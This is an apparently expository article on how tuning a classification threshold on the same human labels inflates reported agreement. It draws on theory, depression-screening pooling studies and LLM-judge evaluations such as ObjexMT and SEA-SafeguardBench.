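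The best J is equivalent to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are (*Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests*, 2020). *Crossing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Boundary* (Cui, Li and Liu, 2025) proves the classical formula for how large this distance gets by chance when the two distributions are really the same.

If the score is useless, every order of the labels is equally likely. There are C(2m, m) orders, the number of ways to pick which m of the 2m steps go up. To count the walks that reach a height of r steps, take one and find the point where it first gets there. From that point on, turn every step up into a step down, and every step down into a step up. The original walk went from r back to 0, so the altered one goes from r to 2r. Any walk that ends at 2r must pass r on the way, so the change can be undone and each original walk matches exactly one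 altered walk. A walk that ends at 2r has m + r steps up and m − r steps down, and there are C(2m, m − r) of those. Therefore

P(best J ≥ r/m) = C(2m, m − r) / C(2m, m)

The average height of the peak, in steps, is the sum of these probabilities for r = 1, 2, …, m. The numbers C(2m, k) for all k from 0 to 2m add up to 4^m and are symmetric around the middle one, so the numerators add up to half of 4^m − C(2m, m). Dividing by C(2m, m), and by m to turn steps into units of J, gives

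average best J = (4^m / C(2m, m) − 1) / (2m)

For three positives and three negatives, *Finite sampling inequalities* (2015) lists probabilities of 0.75, 0.30 and 0.05 for reaching one, two and three steps. They add up to 1.10, and a third of that is 0.37, which matches the formula's result of (64/20 − 1)/6 = 0.37.

When half the human labels are yes, J equals kappa, because chance agreement is 0.5 however often the LLM answers yes, and both measures reduce to twice the accuracy minus 1. The table shows results for a judge that assigns scores at random and then has its threshold tuned.

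| Items (half positive) | Average tuned kappa | Average tuned accuracy | Chance of a kappa of 0.2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 14% |
| 200 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 2% |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.53 | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.52 | under 0.1% |

The true kappa is 0 at every threshold, so there is no selection loss and the second column is all reporting gap. With many items, the average gap is close to 1.25 divided by the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

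### When the score is informative

Chance matters less when the score predicts the human labels well. True agreement peaks at the best threshold and falls on both sides, so a threshold far from the peak will show the highest agreement only in a very lucky sample. How far the chosen threshold is from the best one depends on how quickly true agreement falls, compared with how quickly the noise grows, with distance from the peak.

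If a threshold is a distance d from the best one, its true agreement is lower by about a × d², because a smooth curve is close to a parabola near its peak. The constant a is larger for a sharper peak. The two thresholds give different labels only to items that score between them. Out of n items, about n × f × d do, where f is the share of items per point of the scale near the peak. Chance changes the number of correct labels among these items by roughly the square root of how many there are, so the noise in the comparison, as a share of all n items, is about √(f × d / n).

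For small d, the square root of d is much larger than d², so noise dominates and thresholds near the peak are hard to tell apart. For large d, the loss dominates. They balance when

a × d² = √(f × d / n), which gives d³ = f / (a² × n)

The chosen threshold therefore tends to miss the best one by a distance that shrinks as n^(−1/3). The reporting gap and the selection loss are both about as large as a × d² at that distance, so they shrink as n^(−2/3). With eight times as many labels, the typical miss halves and the optimism falls to a quarter. *Cube Root Asymptotics* (Kim and Pollard, 1990) gives the general theory for estimates of this kind. *Optimal third root asymptotic bounds in the statistical estimation of thresholds* (Merkl and Mohammadi, 2007) proves that no method can improve on these rates if it assumes only that the two score distributions are smooth and cross once. A better search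 method can reduce the selection loss only by a constant factor.

The constants are known too. In large samples, the measured curve near its peak behaves like Brownian motion (a continuous random walk) minus a parabola. *The maximum of Brownian motion with parabolic drift* (Janson, Louchard and Martin-Löf, 2010) calculates that the maximum of this process averages 0.996 in standard units, and gives a rule for converting to other units. *Moments of the location of the maximum of Brownian motion* (Janson, 2012) gives a relation that implies three quarters of the optimism is reporting gap and one quarter is selection loss. The split was more even in the refund example, where the shop had only two thresholds to choose from.

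These results give numbers for a simple model in which the scores of positives and negatives follow two bell curves of equal width. The best J is 0.38 if the curves are one standard deviation apart, as in Holzmann and Klar's example, and 0.68 if they are two apart. The table gives the optimism in J for classes of equal size. The figures for the useless score are exact, and the others are large-sample approximations.

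| Items | Useless score (best J = 0) | Weak score (0.38) | Good score (0.68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.084 | 0.069 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| 5,000 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

Tuning the threshold on the evaluation data inflates a weak judge's agreement more than a good one's, so the difference between them looks smaller than it is. This extra inflation shrinks slowly as the data set grows, because the inflation for a useless score falls only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labeled examples.

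The good score in this model has a true sensitivity and specificity of 84% at its best threshold. With the reporting gap added, the approximation predicts that a threshold tuned on 40 items will show about 89% for each, and one tuned on 200 items about 86%. *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008) reports close to the same values from simulation, 90% and 86%.

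Optimism is an average over samples, so a single reported figure can still be too low. With 200 items and the good score, J at a fixed threshold has a standard error of about 0.05, roughly the same as the optimism, and an unlucky sample can cancel the bias entirely. As n grows, the optimism shrinks faster than the standard error, so sampling error matters more in a very large tuning set. With a few hundred labels, the two matter about equally, but a confidence interval that treats the threshold as fixed in advance accounts only for sampling error.

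Huang (2026), in *Cross-Audit Projection for Model Risk Prediction*, proved that the n^(−2/3) rate also holds when the analyst fits the weights of several features along with the threshold. An LLM user does this when combining several judges' scores with weights fitted to the human labels. Huang also proved that both error rates are too low on average, so sensitivity and specificity are both overstated.

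In Huang's simulations, the extra weights increased the bias in the in-sample error rate, which was weighted so that a miss counted three times as much as a false positive. In one scenario, with 100 positives and 100 negatives, the in-sample rate was too low by 0.038 on average when the rule combined three features, and by 0.059 when three features of pure noise were added. With 500 of each class, the figures fell to 0.014 and 0.021. The theory predicts that five times as much data reduces the bias to 34% of its former size, or 0.013 and 0.020.

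### Coarse scales

When a judge uses only a few distinct scores, there are fewer thresholds to choose from, and so fewer chances that one matches the labels by luck. For the useless score on 100 balanced items, the average tuned kappa is 0.12 with no ties, 0.09 with ten equally common values, 0.07 with five, and 0.04 with two. Real LLM scores are rarely spread so evenly. When most answers share a single value, as in Merdjanovska and colleagues' movie reviews, fewer of the thresholds are useful, and the optimism is probably smaller. Token probabilities and averaged ratings remove most of the ties, which brings the optimism closer to that of a score without ties.

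The n^(−2/3) rate also requires a smooth peak with thresholds arbitrarily close to the best one, but on a five-point scale the next threshold may be clearly worse. Lipton and colleagues point out that if the number of thresholds is fixed and the measure is accuracy, the probability of choosing the wrong one falls exponentially as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on the margin between the best threshold and the second best. Once the same threshold is chosen in nearly every sample, almost no optimism remains.

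A coarse scale's reported agreement is closer to the truth, but that is not a reason to prefer one. Its best achievable agreement may be lower, because a coarse scale can give the same score to items that the right threshold would separate.

### Rare positives

When positives are rare, they cause most of the noise in J, because each one changes sensitivity by a large amount. For a useless score on 100 items, the average best J is 0.12 with 50 positives, about 0.19 with 10, and 0.50 with one. With one positive, the best cut is just below it, where sensitivity is 1 and specificity is the share of negatives that scored lower. J equals that share, which averages one half because the positive is equally likely to be anywhere in the order. Cui and colleagues give a step-by-step count for classes of any size.

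Tuning the threshold barely inflates accuracy when positives are rare. With 10 positives among 100 items, answering no to everything is right 90% of the time, and tuning a useless score raises this to only 90.1% on average. A threshold beats the all-no answer only if more positives than negatives score above it, which seldom happens by chance at this base rate. Accuracy is still uninformative here, because a useless score can reach 90%.

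F1 is more prone to this inflation. Suppose again that one item in 100 is positive and the score is useless. If the positive has the r-th highest score, the best threshold is just below it, which gives one true positive and r − 1 false positives, so F1 is 2/(1 + r). Averaged over the 100 possible positions, this is 0.084. The best achievable F1 is 0.020, from labelling everything yes, so the reported figure is on average more than four times too high.

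This search also tends to find a threshold that is too high. The tuned threshold labels every item yes only if the positive item has the lowest score. In the other 99 cases out of 100, the analyst chooses a higher threshold and expects it to be selective on new data.

The winner's curse that Lipton and colleagues describe takes its name from auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. They show that for F1 it can persist in very large samples. Suppose the item with the highest score happens to be positive, which has probability b, the base rate. A threshold that labels only this item yes has one true positive and no false positives, so its F1 is 2/(1 + nb). Labelling everything yes gives 2b/(1 + b). The threshold with a single yes looks better as long as n is below 1/b². (Lipton and colleagues use a slightly different expression for F1 and put the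 limit at (1 − b)/b², which is almost the same when b is small.)

The limit is 100 items at a base rate of 10%, 10,000 at 1%, and a million at 0.1%. Below the limit, adding labels doesn't change the chance, b, that this one lucky item beats the best policy, and other high thresholds that depend on a handful of items can also beat it. Lipton and colleagues simulated a useless score with a million items per run and 10,000 runs for each base rate. As they lowered the base rate, the chosen thresholds shifted from labelling almost everything yes to labelling almost everything no.

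The underlying problem is that F1 estimates are more reliable at some thresholds than at others. The F1 of labelling everything yes depends on all n items and hardly varies from sample to sample, while the F1 at a very high threshold depends on the few items above it and varies a great deal. Picking the threshold with the highest F1 favours thresholds whose F1 varies most, even if they are worse on average.

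### Many categories

Setting a separate threshold for each category biases every category's agreement figure upward. Ordinary sampling errors partly cancel in a macro average because they are positive for some categories and negative for others, but this bias remains because it is upward in every category.

Suppose a judge's scores are unrelated to the human labels in 20 categories, each with its own 50 positives and 50 negatives, and the analyst tunes a threshold for each category. The tuned J for a single category has an expected value of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.066. Averaging over the 20 categories leaves the expected value at 0.12 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.015. The average therefore looks precise and well above zero, although the true J is 0 in every category.

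The overstatement is larger for rare categories. On a set like the one Shetty and colleagues used for their rarest type of finding, with roughly 26 positives in about 255 sentences, an uninformative score would reach an average J of about 0.12 at its best threshold. Their system's scores were informative, so its J was probably inflated by less, but the figure for that category is still the least reliable of the four.

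Using a single threshold for all categories reduces the overstatement, because fitting the threshold to chance patterns in one category also affects the results in the others. But a single threshold can't correct for differences between the categories' scores.

### Trying several prompts or models

The discussion so far assumes a fixed scorer. In practice, people often try several prompts, models or scales on the same human labels, tune a threshold for each, and report the best combination. They are then searching a much larger set of candidates than the thresholds for a single scorer.

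For useless judges with independent scores, the reflection formula gives the median tuned kappa. With 100 balanced items, it is 0.10 for one judge, 0.22 for the best of ten, and 0.30 for the best of 100. The first few judges add most of the inflation, and later ones add less because very high kappas are so improbable. The chance that the reported kappa reaches 0.2 rises from 14% with one judge to 77% with ten.

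Choosing the best of several judges inflates reported agreement even when the judges are good. Suppose ten judges each have 80% accuracy at a fixed threshold and make independent errors. On 100 items, the best of them will score about 86% on average. Tuning the threshold of a single judge of this quality adds less, raising its reported accuracy about 3 points above the best achievable under the two-bell-curve model. Choosing among judges adds more because two judges can disagree about any item, whereas two thresholds on the same score give different labels only to items whose scores fall between them. The inflation from choosing among equally good judges also shrinks more slowly as the number of items n grows, in proportion to 1/√n.

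Ten rewordings of one prompt will usually give similar scores and make many of the same errors, so they aren't independent judges and the real inflation is smaller than these figures. Some prompts are also better than others, in which case part of the improvement from a search is real. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of the errors that LLM annotation introduces into research, found gaps of 5 percentage points and more on some tasks between the best prompt and the average over all reasonable prompts. It describes its best-prompt results as an optimistic scenario. Such a gap reflects both real differences between prompts and luck, and the in-sample figures alone can't show how much is due to each.

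Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, advise researchers to set a target level of agreement beforehand and stop refining the prompt once they reach it. This limits the number of attempts, but a lucky sample reaches the target sooner, so the agreement measured at that point is still biased upward. Their workflow therefore evaluates the selected prompt in a separate step.

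With very few labels, scores may barely separate the candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports tests of MIPROv2, a program that automatically searches for better prompts. In some runs, six to nine candidates tied for the best score on 16 validation items, and MIPROv2 kept the first of them.

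## How large is the overstatement when it is measured?

To measure the overstatement directly, researchers need to know a threshold's true performance, which takes far more labelled items than a normal evaluation has. The best data for this come from depression questionnaires. Patients' answers add up to a score, and an interviewer separately establishes whether they have major depression. Researchers then choose the score at which a result counts as positive, often on the same patients they use to report accuracy. So many teams have done this with the same questionnaires that others can pool the patients and treat them as a whole population.

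A depression questionnaire resembles a frozen scorer because its wording is fixed and only the threshold depends on the interview results, but its scores are distributed differently from an LLM's. The nine-question PHQ-9, one of the most common questionnaires, gives scores from 0 to 27, which is more distinct values than most LLMs use when they state a number but far fewer than token probabilities provide. Most people without depression score close to 0, whereas LLMs' stated confidences cluster near the top of their range. Only about one in ten patients in these data has depression, so sensitivity is estimated from few people. An LLM evaluation with more positives would estimate sensitivity more precisely, and tuning would probably inflate it less.

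### 44,503 patients and one questionnaire

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 (10%) had major depression. In the pool, J was highest at a threshold of 8, where sensitivity was 80.4% and specificity was 82.0%. To imitate ordinary studies, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples from the pool at each of four sizes (100, 200, 500 and 1,000 people) and picked the threshold with the highest J in each sample.

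In samples of 100 people, the chosen thresholds ranged from 2 to 21, which is most of the scale. Only 17% of the samples led to a threshold of 8, and 45% led to one from 7 to 9. In samples of 1,000 people, the thresholds ranged only from 5 to 11. A third of these samples led to a threshold of 8, and 79% led to one from 7 to 9.

The table shows how many percentage points the average reported figures were above or below the pool's values at 8. The J column is the sum of the errors in sensitivity and specificity. The last column shows what the J error would be if it shrank from its value at 100 people at the n^(−2/3) rate that theory predicts for large samples.

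| People per sample | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | J predicted by n^(−2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 | +0.6 | +7.0 | (start) |
| 200 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +4.6 | +4.4 |
| 500 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.6 | +1.2 | +1.5 |

The prediction fits well. With 1,000 samples per row, chance could move the J errors by about 0.8 points either way in the first row and 0.3 in the last, so the small differences mean little.

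Levis and colleagues also measured accuracy in the same samples with the threshold fixed at 8. Small samples still gave scattered results, but the average error was at most 0.8 points in sensitivity and 0.1 points in specificity at every sample size. The bias therefore comes from choosing the threshold on the sample, and a small sample makes it worse.

Nearly all of the bias is in sensitivity, because a sample of 100 has only about ten depressed people. Most of it doesn't show up in accuracy, because the errors in the first row amount to only 1.2 points of accuracy at this base rate.

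The pool is an imperfect model of a real population because the researchers ignored differences between the original studies and combined several kinds of diagnostic interview. They say clinicians should not adopt the threshold of 8 from this exercise. The biases were similar when they repeated the sampling with only one type of interview. They tested only thresholds chosen by J.

### The part these figures leave out

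The 7.0 points are the reporting gap, which is the difference between the reported J and the best J in the pool. They do not include the selection loss.

Cilluffo, Fasola and colleagues (2019), in *Overrating Classifier Performance in ROC Analysis*, ran simulations from which we can calculate both parts. One simulation used 1,000 samples of 50 people, with a base rate of 60% and scores drawn from two bell curves two standard deviations apart. For each sample, they chose the threshold that maximised J and calculated its true performance from the curves.

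| | J |
|---|---|
| Reported on the tuning data | 0.740 |
| Best achievable | 0.683 |
| Delivered by the chosen threshold | 0.654 |

The reporting gap is 0.057 and the selection loss is 0.029, which add up to an optimism of 0.086. The reported error rate averaged 13.1%, while the true rate averaged 17.1%. The reporting gap is two thirds of the optimism here, but three quarters in the large-sample theory. If the questionnaire data split in a similar way, the full optimism at 100 people would be about 9 or 10 points of J instead of 7.

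The theory predicts an optimism of about 0.12 for this set-up, noticeably more than the simulation shows. The prediction is an approximation for large samples, and this sample has only 50 people. Cilluffo and colleagues also tried only 30 evenly spaced thresholds, which limits how much the best threshold can gain by chance.

### A second questionnaire

The Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale screens women during pregnancy and after birth. In *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools*, Bhandari, Levis and colleagues (2021) applied the same sampling method to 13,255 participants, 12.3% of whom had major depression. The best threshold in this pool is 11, with a sensitivity of 78.7% and a specificity of 83.4%.

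| People per sample | Thresholds chosen | Samples that chose 11 | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 to 17 | 30% | +6.5 | −1.3 | +5.2 |
| 200 | 6 to 16 | 35% | +4.2 | −1.1 | +3.1 |
| 500 | 6 to 14 | 53% | +1.8 | −1.0 | +0.8 |
| 1,000 | 8 to 13 | 71% | +1.4 | −1.0 | +0.4 |

The error in J starts a little lower than for the PHQ-9 and falls faster. An n^(−2/3) rate starting from 5.2 would give 3.3, 1.8 and 1.1, and the last two are well above the measured values. This is probably because scores are whole numbers, so the rate stops applying once most samples lead to the same threshold. The PHQ-9 also uses whole numbers, but its neighbouring thresholds seem to be harder to tell apart, since only a third of the largest samples led to the best one. An LLM rating scale could behave like either questionnaire, depending on how much better the best threshold is than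 the next best.

Averages hide large errors in individual samples. Among the Edinburgh samples of 100, those that led to a threshold between 5 and 8 gave a sensitivity 16.0 points above the pool's value at a threshold of 11, and a specificity 19.6 points below it. Those that led to a threshold between 14 and 17 gave a sensitivity 6.3 points below the pool's value and a specificity 10.7 points above it. Some of this is an effect of the threshold itself, since a lower one catches more depressed people. A reader who sees a very high sensitivity should therefore check the threshold and the specificity before attributing it to a good test or a lucky sample.

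### Changing one condition at a time

Simulated scores let researchers vary the base rate and the shape of the score distribution separately, which they can't easily do with real patients. Leeflang and colleagues generated 2,000 data sets for each condition. The full account is in Leeflang's doctoral thesis, *Systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy* (2008).

In their basic set-up, where half the people have the disease and the true sensitivity is 84%, the median reported sensitivity is 90% with 40 people and 86% with 200. The 90% figure is rough, because with only 20 positives sensitivity can only change in steps of five points. In Cilluffo and colleagues' similar set-up with 50 people, the average reported sensitivity and specificity were both about 87%.

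With 200 people, tuning produced an overstatement of more than five points in 27% of the data sets. If the threshold had been fixed at its best value, sampling error alone would have overstated sensitivity by that much in about 7%. With 40 people, the figures are 60% and 36%.

The bias is larger for the rarer class. At a base rate of 10%, Leeflang found a median error of 5.9 points in sensitivity and 3.6 in specificity, while at 90% the errors were 2.2 and 6.7. The type of distribution had little effect on the average bias, but its exact shape could matter. Sensitivity was overstated by more than five points in 35% of the data sets with one skewed distribution, and in 60% with another of the same family. LLM scores often bunch at a few values, so the bias in an LLM evaluation could be larger or smaller than the bell-curve figures.

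Leeflang and colleagues used data sets of 40 people to test several ways to reduce the bias. In one, they assumed a shape for the two score distributions, such as a bell curve, estimated each distribution's mean and spread from the data, and calculated the best threshold and its accuracy from the fitted curves. Another was leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one person, chooses the threshold on the rest, labels the removed person, and repeats this for everyone. They also smoothed the ROC curve, a plot of sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and took the highest J from the smoothed curve.

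| Method | Median error in sensitivity | Median error in specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curves, when the true shapes are skewed | −13 to −2 | +7 to +8 |
| Gamma curves (a flexible, skewed shape) | −2 to +3 | +1 to +4 |
| Leave-one-out | −2 to +4 | −5 to −1 |
| Smoothed ROC curve | −2 to +3 | −4 to +3 |

Fitting bell curves to the scores worked very well when the scores followed them, giving an estimate of 85% when the true value was 84%. When the scores were skewed, the correction was sometimes worse than the original problem. A sample of 40 is too small to show which case applies, so Leeflang and colleagues advise against this method in general. It also looks like a poor choice for LLM scores that cluster at 95. The other methods kept the median errors within five points, though leave-one-out understated specificity for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

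These methods reduce the bias but leave much of the uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, Leeflang and colleagues recommend having at least 100 people with the disease and 100 without before choosing a threshold from the data. That is a modest standard, because even in samples of those 200 people, 27% of the results were more than five points too high.

They also looked for the bias in published research, using five systematic reviews that included both studies that had fixed their threshold in advance and studies that had chosen it on their own data. They compared the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. This ratio was 1.71 times as high in the studies that had tuned their threshold (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.82). If sensitivity and specificity are both 84% with a fixed threshold, this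 increase would raise both to 87.4%. The interval is wide, and studies that tune their thresholds may differ in other ways, so tuning might not explain the whole difference.

Researchers can estimate the overstatement within a single study. *1H-MR Spectroscopy as a Decision-Support Tool* used the ratio of two chemicals in brain scans to help distinguish different kinds of lesion. The best threshold had an accuracy of 82.0% on the data used to choose it, and 77.5% under leave-one-out cross-validation.

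### Different thresholds from the same population

The sampling experiments also show that two studies can easily arrive at different thresholds by chance. All of the PHQ-9 samples came from one pool with a single best threshold, yet samples of 100 led to thresholds from 2 to 21. A researcher with only one of these samples might have concluded that its participants needed their own threshold.

Researchers often do conclude this. *'Optimal' cutoff selection in studies of depression screening tool accuracy* (Brehaut, Neupane and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 212 studies of three questionnaires. In 172 of them, the researchers looked for a best threshold, and in 131 of those they found one that differed from the standard. Of these 131 studies, 53 recommended a non-standard threshold. The median study that looked for a best threshold had 194 people, about 20 of them with depression, so the 200-person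 rows above are a fair guide to how much such studies overstate accuracy.

Only 23 of the 147 studies that named a method for choosing the threshold gave a reason for using it. Four had a protocol that specified a method, but none used it in the published study. Bhandari and colleagues found that 13 of 14 recent studies of the Edinburgh scale gave accuracy in the abstract for only the best-performing threshold, which ranged from 8 to 13. Many of the studies' authors attributed an unusual threshold to the group they had studied, and none mentioned small samples or tuning as a possible cause.

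The best thresholds in the 100 original PHQ-9 studies ranged from 3 to 18, a narrower range than in random samples of 100 people. For the Edinburgh scale, the best thresholds in the 49 original studies ranged from 5 to 19, slightly wider than in random samples of 100, but some of those studies were very small (the smallest had 40 people). A spread of this size is therefore poor evidence of real differences between populations, though it doesn't rule them out. Large pooled analyses are a better test, and Levis and colleagues report that several found no substantive differences in accuracy between participant groups.

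The best threshold in the pooled PHQ-9 data did vary with the type of diagnostic interview. It was 10 when clinicians conducted semi-structured interviews, and 8 when the interviews were fully structured and designed for lay interviewers. The interview type determines how the yes-or-no judgement is made, so its equivalent in an LLM evaluation would be the instructions given to the human labellers.

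The same caution applies to LLM scores. If a shop tunes one threshold on 200 messages about refunds and another on 200 about late parcels, and gets 62 and 74, chance could explain the gap. The shop can check this by trying each threshold on the other set. If agreement barely falls, there is little reason to keep two thresholds. Chance is much less likely to explain gaps as wide as those Lyu and Thompson found between LLM judges.

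Selective publication also biases reviews that combine several studies. Researchers tend to report the thresholds that did well in their sample, which are often high if the depressed people in it happened to score high and low if they happened to score low. *Selective cutoff reporting* compared published PHQ-9 results with results at every threshold, using the original data from 30 studies with 11,773 participants. The published results understated sensitivity by a median of 6 points at thresholds below 10 and overstated it by 7 points at thresholds above 10. Averaging more published studies doesn't remove this error, because the same selection affects all of them. Levis and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish accuracy at every threshold, which could be done for an LLM evaluation in a short table.

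Arredondo Montero (2025), in *A tailored fit that doesn't fit all*, argues that reviewers often miss the problem because they misuse QUADAS-2, a standard checklist for assessing bias in diagnostic studies. When a study states a threshold, they assume the researchers set it in advance and rate the risk of bias as low. Arredondo Montero wants authors to declare whether they fixed the threshold beforehand, justify it, test it on independent data and report the results at other thresholds.

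The practice also occurs in evaluations of medical AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined sensitivity and specificity from nine studies of AI systems for detecting breast cancer. Three studies set the threshold to match a human reader's specificity, and four used the vendor's threshold or one built into the model. The other two chose the threshold with the highest J on the same data they used to report accuracy.

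## What happens in LLM evaluations that tune on their own human labels?

Some LLM evaluations, like those two mammography studies, choose a threshold on the same labels they use to report agreement. One of them, *ObjexMT* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025), gives enough detail for readers to rebuild its results. It tested how well language models can state the aim of a conversation in one sentence. Each conversation came with a reference sentence, so marking an answer meant deciding whether the two sentences described the same aim. The judge, GPT-4.1, gave each pair a similarity score from 0 to 1 and one of four categories (exact match, high, moderate or low similarity).

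Two experts discussed 100 of these pairs and agreed on a category for each. The categories "exact" and "high" counted as matches, which gave 39 matches and 61 non-matches. The researchers then tried every threshold from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the highest F1, choosing the lowest if several tied. The chosen threshold was 0.61, with an F1 of 0.826, a precision of 0.717 and a recall of 0.974.

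These figures determine the whole table. A recall of 0.974 on 39 matches means the judge found 38 of them. A precision of 0.717 means those 38 were among the judge's 53 yes labels, so the other 15 were wrong.

| | Experts: match | Experts: no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: match** | 38 | 15 | 53 |
| **Judge: no match** | 1 | 46 | 47 |
| **Total** | 39 | 61 | 100 |

Accuracy is (38 + 46) / 100 = 0.84. Chance agreement is 0.53 × 0.39 + 0.47 × 0.61 = 0.493, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.493) / (1 − 0.493) = 0.68. Calling every pair a match would give an F1 of 0.56, so the score is informative.

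Most of the judge's errors are false positives, though. It finds 53 matches where the experts found 39, because maximizing F1 can mean accepting false positives to avoid missing matches. With a best F1 of 0.826, the break-even probability is 41%, so the threshold can let in a group in which most pairs don't match. Kim and colleagues also chose the lower threshold when two tied, to avoid missing matches. But a match here means that the tested model answered correctly, so false positives make the models look better than the experts would judge them.

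### How firmly 100 labels fix the threshold

Kim and colleagues repeated the search on 1,000 bootstrap samples, each made by drawing 100 pairs from the original 100 with replacement. The 95% interval for the threshold ran from 0.45 to 0.90, which is nearly half the scale.

Part of that interval may contain no scores. Because ties went to the lowest threshold, 0.61 could be chosen only if 0.60 did worse, so at least one pair must have scored 0.60 or just above it. If the next score GPT-4.1 used was 0.65 or 0.70, all thresholds between 0.61 and that score would give identical labels. The interval doesn't show how many labels would change from one end to the other.

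A later version of the benchmark used 300 labelled pairs. Its threshold was 0.66, well inside the earlier interval, and its F1 was 0.891, an increase of 0.065. This increase can't be used to judge optimism, because both the sample and the labels changed. A larger tuning set should, if anything, lower the in-sample F1. At a fixed threshold, F1 on 100 pairs like these has a standard error of about 0.04, so chance alone could explain much of the increase.

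In the two-bell-curve model, with 39 positives among 100 items and a score of about this quality, tuning for F1 inflates it by roughly 0.05. As a rough estimate, then, the first figure would be nearer 0.78 than 0.83 on new pairs. GPT-4.1's scores probably have many ties, which would make the inflation smaller.

### Which figures the tuning inflates

Kim and colleagues fixed the threshold before comparing any models and used it for all of them. They say this rules out "model-specific tuning or test-set peeking", and they are right about the comparison between models. Each model's accuracy comes from more than 4,200 conversations, and nobody searched for a threshold that favored a particular model. The judge's agreement with the two experts, however, is an in-sample figure.

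A badly placed threshold can still shift every model's accuracy at once. To check for this without any tuning, the researchers used the judge's category instead of the score, counting "exact" and "high" as correct.

| Model | Accuracy at 0.61 | 95% interval | Accuracy from categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.515 | 0.501 to 0.530 | 0.473 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.441 | 0.426 to 0.456 | 0.400 |
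| Qwen3-235B | 0.441 | 0.427 to 0.457 | 0.399 |

Claude's lead over GPT-4.1 barely changes, from 7.4 percentage points to 7.3, so the ranking doesn't depend on this threshold. But all three accuracies drop by about four points, and each falls outside its own 95% interval. The intervals account for uncertainty from which conversations were in the benchmark, but not for uncertainty in the threshold.

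The check can't show which level is right, because both columns come from the same judge. On the tuning pairs, applying the threshold gave 14 more matches per 100 than the experts found, and a count with errors like that needs its own correction.

The tuning set also leaves out part of the benchmark. The plan was to take 25 pairs from each of four data sets, but the 100 pairs came from only three (56, 22 and 22). The missing data set supplies about a third of the conversations used to compare the models. Setting aside some of the 100 pairs as a test set would have reduced the optimism but wouldn't have exposed this problem, because the test pairs would have come from the same three data sets. Kim and colleagues list a possible mismatch between the tuning set and the benchmark among their limitations. For future work they propose collecting more labels, from all four data sets, and measuring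 how often annotators agree. The two experts worked jointly, so there is no kappa between them, which would be the natural comparison for the judge's 0.68.

### Sweeping thresholds on a benchmark

Other researchers have tried many thresholds on a benchmark to see whether the usual one works well. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) evaluated safeguard models, which flag harmful prompts and responses, on 21,640 texts in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. The score comes from the probabilities a model assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe", and developers usually set the threshold at 0.5.

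For two models fine-tuned for this job, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 was highest at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that a fixed threshold of 0.5 is often a poor choice and may considerably understate how good such models are. They also prompted Gemma-3 27B, a general-purpose model, to do the same task. Its results hardly changed with the threshold, and it flagged too many texts at most settings.

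Part of the shift from 0.5 to 0.1 occurs because F1 peaks at a threshold below 0.5 even when the score is calibrated. But a calibrated model whose F1 peaks at a threshold of 0.1 would have a best F1 of only 0.2. Both fine-tuned models score far higher, so they must be giving many harmful texts probabilities that are too low.

A shift this large on a benchmark this big is unlikely to be due to chance, even though many of the texts are translations of each other and so aren't independent. But the peak F1 is still an in-sample figure, and it doesn't show whether a threshold of 0.1 would suit other data.

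Tasawong and colleagues compare the models mainly by the area under the precision–recall curve, not by their best F1. This area summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, so the researchers don't need to choose one. But it doesn't describe the labels a user would get at any one threshold, and it still depends on how the researchers turned human judgements into yes or no. They labelled a text "sensitive" when its annotators reached no clear majority for safe or harmful. For scoring, they counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. Reversing either decision could move the best threshold.

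Trying fewer thresholds makes it less likely that the best one looks good by chance. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* compares thresholds of 25, 50 and 75 for three models that rated whether studies belonged in each of three literature reviews. A threshold of 50 gave the highest balanced accuracy in six of the nine combinations of model and review, and 75 did in two. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B had a balanced accuracy of 56.2% at all three thresholds. Readers can judge how much the choice of threshold matters because the study reports results for all three, rather than only the best result for each model.

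### Youden cuts for safety classifiers

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers to recognise harmful text, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They evaluated them on 100 harmful and 100 benign texts from ToxiGen, a toxicity data set they hadn't used in training. They set each classifier's threshold by maximising Youden's J and reported accuracy and F1 at that threshold. They describe no separate set for choosing the thresholds, so they apparently chose them on the same 200 texts they used to measure accuracy and F1.

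The table adds J, which follows from the published precision and recall, and an estimate of the optimism from the two-bell-curve model.

| Classifier | Threshold | Accuracy | F1 | J | Estimated optimism in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.900 | 0.896 | 0.80 | 2 points |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.60 | 3 points |
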